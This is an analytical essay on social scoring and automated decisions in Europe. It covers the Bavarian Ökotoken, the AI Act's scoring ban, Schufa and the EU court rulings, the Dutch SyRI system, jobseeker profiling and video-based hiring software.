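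In September the right-wing AfD tried to stop the project in the state parliament. The debate, recorded in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Bayerische Wirtschaft vor grüner Inflation und Dirigismus schützen III* (2022), produced better arguments than the comparison with China. Gerd Mannes of the AfD pointed out that the token would reward someone for taking the bus but not for walking the same distance, because nobody records the walk. He argued that the state would have to monitor everything to avoid such false incentives. This is a weakness in the design, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because a government can accept an imperfect incentive, as it does when it subsidises bus tickets without paying people who walk.

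Mannes also argued that a voluntary scheme could become compulsory later. A working system for recording behaviour would make that change easier, but the change would still need a further political decision, which people could oppose. Supporters replied that the scheme was voluntary and anonymous. One of them added that a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, would avoid central storage of data. But a record spread over many computers can still reveal who did what. The best protection would be to collect no names, as a bakery does when it stamps a card for each loaf and gives away the tenth. Every other party group voted against the AfD's motion.

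The Ökotoken has almost nothing in common with the Chinese court blacklist, which is involuntary and contains only penalties. It is closer to Rongcheng's system. In both, a government decides which behaviour is good, counts it in points and rewards it in a different area of life, and both offered swimming as a reward. The big difference is that Rongcheng could also deduct points and restrict travel and schooling for people with the lowest scores. The Bavarian plan also covered a much narrower range of conduct, although green behaviour can include shopping and leisure as well as transport.

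The line between reward and penalty is not always clear. Suppose a pool charges everyone six euros and then raises the price to eight, with two euros off for token holders. People who refuse to take part now pay two euros more than before, even if the government calls the discount a reward. Similar worries came up in Bologna, whose planned scheme was cited as a parallel in the Bavarian debate. Dingler (2022), in *Punkte für das Karmakonto*, warned that such a bonus system could deepen social discrimination. Someone who works nights where no buses run has fewer chances to earn points than someone who lives near a tram stop.

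The Ökotoken never got far enough to test any of this. In February 2023 the budget motion *Haushaltsplan 2023* (Mannes, Bergmüller and Henkel, 2023) still described it as a "gamified" first stage of a Chinese-style system. When Köhler (2024) asked about its future in *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 30.01.2024*, the ministry said it was not continuing the project. Similar rewards do exist in Bavaria. *German town prints its own cash to cut CO2 emissions* (Mayer, 2026) describes the Chiemgauer, a regional currency that residents can earn through climate-friendly choices and spend in local shops. One bookseller estimated that 10 to 15% of customers paid with it.

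### A worldwide trend or an unworkable idea

*The Global Age of Algorithm* agrees with Lobe that scoring is dangerous, but objects to treating it as peculiarly Chinese. Its examples include Affirm, a San Francisco lender that has experimented since 2013 with using social media data to judge car buyers, and Lenddo, a Hong Kong company that told debtors' Facebook friends when the debtors missed a payment. The essay calls the trend global and irreversible. In *Super-Scoring*, Gapski and Packard (2021) describe a possible new principle of government that merges points from different areas of life, such as creditworthiness, health and learning. China is their prominent example, but they also include Western societies.

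There is a good case, though, that an all-purpose score is impractical. Someone in a scheme like Rongcheng's who gains 50 points for charity work and loses 50 for missing a loan payment would be back at 1,000, level with a neighbour who did neither. A bank would want to know about the loan and a charity about the volunteering, so both would ignore the total and ask for the underlying record. Boston's ambulances illustrate the same problem for a city rather than a person. This may be partly why China ended up with separate lists and records.

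The impracticality is only limited reassurance, because a score that is useless to a bank can still help a government reward obedience, which doesn't require accurate predictions. A state can also do without a score. The court blacklist restricts debtors' travel based only on whether they are listed, and in Xinjiang three crude categories were enough. Lobe's warning holds up better as a worry that penalties will spread from one area of life to another than as a prediction that everyone would get a grade.

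### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act's ban on social scoring, in force since 2 February 2025, addresses the same worry. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to them being treated unfavourably, either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities. A housing office would very likely break it by using AI to rate applicants' social media posts and then moving the low scorers down its waiting list.

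CityScore is outside the ban because it rates services. The Ökotoken would probably have been legal too, because it was voluntary and offered rewards without sanctions. It might not have counted as AI either, because the Act's definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as "one bus ride, one token". For the same reason, the ban might not cover a much harsher scheme in which a town deducted points according to a fixed table and barred low scorers from its schools. Residents would then have to rely on data protection law and their constitutional rights.

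Ratings for a specific purpose also remain legal if they comply with other laws. A bank can still turn down a borrower who has missed payments, and a car insurer can charge more for hard braking, as long as the consequence is proportionate. In both cases, the data come from the same area of life that the decision affects.

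## Automated decisions on credit, welfare and jobs

A bank that turns someone down over missed payments may be acting lawfully, yet the applicant may never learn the reason. Lobe thinks such ignorance is typical of life under software. He objects to opacity, which means that the people affected can't find out how a result was reached because the process is secret or too complicated. Opacity is most serious in automated decisions, which software makes without meaningful human judgement and which can deprive someone of a flat or an income.

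### Josef K. at the computer

Lobe thinks that people judged by computers are in the same position as Josef K. in Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Guards arrest K. without telling him which authority sent them. He has to find the courtroom himself, and he never learns what he is accused of. In Lobe's view, people turned away by a computer system can't know why it rejected them or who wrote its code, and they find "nothing and no one to hold responsible, nowhere to lodge an appeal".

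This combines the claims that the reasons are secret, that nobody is responsible, and that there is no remedy. Each can be true without the others. A speed camera can produce a fine with hardly any human involvement, but the letter gives the driver's speed, names the authority and explains how to object. An English jury gives no reasons, yet the person it convicts can appeal. A bank may fully explain a refusal to someone who can do nothing about it, because nobody has a right to a loan.

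Lobe's main examples are a door that face recognition keeps shut and a platform that deletes a comment. He mentions a stronger example only in passing, the no-fly list, where people end up without being consulted or notified. *The Trial* is an odd choice as a "metatheory of the programmed society", since everyone who torments K. is a human being. Kafka imagined a court that gives no reasons and offers no remedies long before computers. This suggests that the cause lies in how institutions treat people, and that software mainly makes it easier to treat many people this way.

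Judging by their headlines, none of Lobe's taz essays from August 2022 to June 2026 is about credit scores, benefits or hiring software. The closest is "Das Geschäft der Datenbroker" ("The Business of the Data Brokers"), of 30 November 2022. According to its summary, the data broker market is unregulated and some brokers know more than intelligence agencies. In *Datenbroker*, a worksheet for vocational schools based on the essay, Schweitzer and Moxon (2023) write that brokers build consumer profiles and sell them to advertisers and retailers.

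"Unregulated" is too strong for Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied to data brokers since 2018 and lets people ask a company what data it holds on them. But they need to know which company to ask, and few people could name a broker. Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018), in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* ("A Scored Society Needs Transparency"), cite the American broker Acxiom, which by its own account offered data on 44 million Germans in 2013. The Kafka comparison suits this trade quite well, because an error in a broker's file can pass through several buyers who did not make it.

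### From the credit bureau to the bank

Germany's credit bureaus fit Lobe's argument better than Google, which he describes as a kind of credit-rating agency. The best known is Schufa, which rates people's creditworthiness and sells the ratings to banks and other companies, as Kunow (2021) explains in *Das Geschäft mit den Scores* ("The Business with Scores"). Renting a flat or getting a phone contract often requires a Schufa check. Online shops also use the score and may require people with low scores to pay in advance.

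Banks, phone companies and shops report contracts and missed payments to Schufa. Schufa compares a person's record with those of past customers and calculates how likely the person is to pay. When someone applies for a loan, the bank requests this score and combines it with its own information, such as the applicant's income. It then approves the loan, refuses it or charges more interest.

When a rejected applicant asks why, the bank may say that the score was too low and that only Schufa can explain it. Schufa can answer that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. Both answers can be honest, because the bank doesn't know Schufa's formula and Schufa doesn't know the bank's cutoff. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which Schufa didn't have to explain the score and only supervisory authorities learned how it was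 calculated.

Bank employees may not be able to help much. *Human in the Loop Praxisbericht Kreditvergabe*, a 2025 lending study by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, lists among the main problems that the people involved don't know the whole process and misunderstand the technology. Lobe is right about the secrecy here, but not quite right that nobody is responsible. Two companies were responsible, though each could send the applicant to the other.

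### How the EU court narrowed the gap

The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect someone significantly. A company may make them only if a law allows it, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human review the case and can contest the result.

After a lender refused an applicant credit, the applicant asked Schufa to explain the score and delete wrong entries. Schufa disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because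 the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally wouldn't have one.

Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2025), a consumer advice centre, summarises the ruling as a ban on basing contract decisions solely on automated scores. This is a good rule of thumb, but it omits the exceptions. The phrase "draws strongly" is difficult to apply. A bank that refuses almost everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it. If another bank gives income, rent and the score equal weight, Schufa could argue that its score did not determine the outcome. A bank could also have an employee approve each result after ten seconds, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the employee exercised no judgement.

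In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why. On 27 February 2025 (C-203/22), the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough. The company could tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, for example that one fewer unpaid bill would have secured the contract. If it claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

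Schufa now discloses much more about its score. Hartmann (2026) reports in *Schufa* that a new score with twelve factors has applied since March, and *Schufa-Score*, a consumer guide, describes a scale with five levels. The factors include missed payments, the age of the oldest bank contract and the time at the current address. Each adds points to a total of at most 999, so people can now look up what counts and check the sum. In a 2018 survey cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues, two out of three Germans wrongly believed that their job and wealth counted towards their score. The legal dispute continues, however, and in October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the score.

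Applicants who know their credit score may still not know why a bank refused them. If one bank required 680 points and another 720, an applicant with 700 could work out exactly how Schufa calculated the score without learning that they were 20 points short at the second bank. HIIG's *Praxisbericht Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (2025) therefore recommends that lenders as well as credit bureaus give plain explanations. It also recommends extending Germany's equal-treatment law to consumer loans and reversing the burden of proof, so that a lender accused of discrimination would have to show that it had not discriminated.

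A remedy also helps only people who notice that something is wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe how Schufa could fail to recognise someone who had moved, open a new file with no payment history, and base a score on the person's address and age. They estimate that it calculated about 430,000 address-based scores a year. Yet in 2017 only 984 people asked Schufa's ombudsman to open a case. The ombudsman accepted 336 and decided 42 in the consumer's favour. He considered this a small number, given that Schufa supplied 400,000 reports a day. The small number is weak evidence of accuracy, because a person must first know about the score, request the file, spot the mix-up and complain.

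### The Dutch search for welfare fraud

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch system for finding fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Under rules from 2014, public agencies could pool data on the residents of a neighbourhood, in 17 categories including work, property, debts and benefits. Software compared the pooled records with a risk model, and the social affairs ministry received reports on people who seemed worth investigating. A report didn't prove fraud or stop anyone's benefit, but the authorities could keep it for up to two years without notifying the person.

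The state also kept the risk model secret, arguing that cheats would adapt to it. This argument is stronger for welfare than for credit. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply to credit bureaus that customers who learn the factors and pay their bills on time are doing what everyone wants. But a benefit cheat who learns that low water use makes a home look unoccupied can leave a tap running. The state therefore has some reason to hide such details from the public, but no reason to hide them from a judge.

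Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may fight fraud with new technology, but found that the intrusion was not justified because the system was too opaque and too hard to check. It also saw a risk of discrimination, because the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The government did not appeal.

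So there was a remedy, contrary to Lobe's third claim, but it took organisations with lawyers to obtain it. A resident who didn't know about a report could hardly have challenged it. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

Even a much better system would produce many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 people receive a benefit and 1% of them cheat. The software catches 80% of the 1,000 cheats, which is 800 people, and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest recipients, which is 4,950. Only 14% of the 5,750 people it flags cheated, yet its makers could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, more than half of the people flagged would be honest.

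The software would still help investigators, since random checks would find only one cheat in every hundred people. The harm to honest recipients depends on what the agency does after the software flags them. They lose little if an official reviews the file and drops the case, but if the agency stops payments before investigating, 4,950 honest people may be unable to pay their rent.

Human review can also have little effect. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* ("Profiling the Unemployed") describes a scoring system that Polish job centres introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories and distribute support accordingly. Clerks could change the category, but they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected to the legal basis.

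*Digitalisiertes Patriarchat* ("Digitalised Patriarchy"; Gress, 2020) describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to sort jobseekers into those with good, medium and poor chances. Critics said it disadvantaged women when the service allocated support. They could make a precise case because a published version of the model showed that being a woman lowered a jobseeker's estimated chances. Publishing the model didn't make it fair, but it let people argue about it, which Lobe thinks code prevents.

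### A bookshelf in a job interview

Software has been changing recruitment quickly for about two decades (Peters, *Robo-Recruiting*, 2020). The Munich company Retorio offered a program that estimated an applicant's personality from a short video. It rated five traits, such as openness and conscientiousness, based on facial expressions, gestures, voice and language.

In 2021 journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, tested the program without access to its code. An actress delivered the same text in different outfits, and her personality scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. The results also changed when the journalists edited videos to add a bookshelf in the background or alter the brightness. Retorio replied that such things influence human interviewers as well.

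The test shows that the scores depended on things unrelated to the job, but not how well they predict performance at work or which groups would lose out across thousands of applications. Retorio's reply is only partly convincing, because prejudices vary from one human interviewer to another. An applicant who annoys one may charm the next, but if 50 employers use the same program, a dark room could count against the applicant 50 times. The applicant would see only the rejections, with no second video for comparison.

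### Black boxes and weak supervision

The journalists' method supports the German writer Kathrin Passig's objection to calling all software a black box, a device whose inner workings nobody can see. Her *50 Jahre Black Box* ("50 Years of Black Box"), published in Merkur in 2017, shows that the complaint is much older than modern machine learning. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to incomprehensible programs in 1976, and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky made a similar point in 1967. The fully understood software that some people want to return to hardly existed.

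Passig recommends testing software from the outside, the way a buyer test-drives a used car without dismantling the engine. Programmers do this even when they can read the code, because it often reveals more errors. She also points out that human judgement is opaque. A bookseller can give a reason for recommending a novel, but that reason may not be what prompted the recommendation. The same is presumably true of a loan officer.

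She warns that software can also produce misleading explanations. One program identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, such as a black cheek patch, but one system had picked the name and a second had then supplied a suitable description. A credit bureau could likewise satisfy a customer with a neat explanation that has little to do with the calculation. The EU court's insistence on the principles "actually applied" formally rules this out, but someone has to check that credit bureaus comply.

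Passig concedes to critics like Lobe that, while she can leave a bank that behaves idiotically, citizens can't easily change their state, and there is only one Schufa. The victims of a bad score are also scattered, unlike the passengers on a crashed plane, so the makers of the scoring system have less reason to fix it. This seems to explain the danger better than the idea that code is mysterious.

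Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that the problem is weak supervision, not scoring itself. Two of them had led a report on scoring for a German advisory council on consumer affairs. They quote a spokesman for North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection authority, who admitted that the authorities lacked the expertise to evaluate the algorithms and could check expert reports only for plausibility. The credit bureaus commissioned and paid for those reports. German law required a "scientifically recognised" method, but such a method can still produce poor forecasts if the data are bad.

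They want bureaus to disclose every factor and its weight, and an independent body to measure how often the forecasts are wrong, both overall and for particular groups. Schufa's new score goes a long way towards meeting the first demand, but publishing its twelve factors does nothing to meet the second. Their research shows why both are necessary. Health insurers publish the rules of their bonus programmes, yet only eight of the 45 programmes studied gave points for not smoking. All 45 gave points for cancer screening, which the researchers think extends life by a few days at best.

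This account fits Schufa and Retorio better than Lobe's does, because outsiders can test both products and a competent authority could demand improvements. It fits SyRI less well. More statisticians could have measured SyRI's false alarms, but they couldn't have settled whether a state may pool 17 kinds of data on everyone in a poor neighbourhood, which Lobe rightly treats as a question about power.

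Besides its bans, the AI Act adopts part of the case for supervision. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, help authorities decide on essential benefits or screen job applicants. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. But for most of these uses they assess their own compliance, which is uncomfortably similar to credit bureaus paying for their own expert reports. It is also doubtful whether a simple points table like Schufa's counts as AI under the Act.

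These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, someone rejected by a program has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two judgments.
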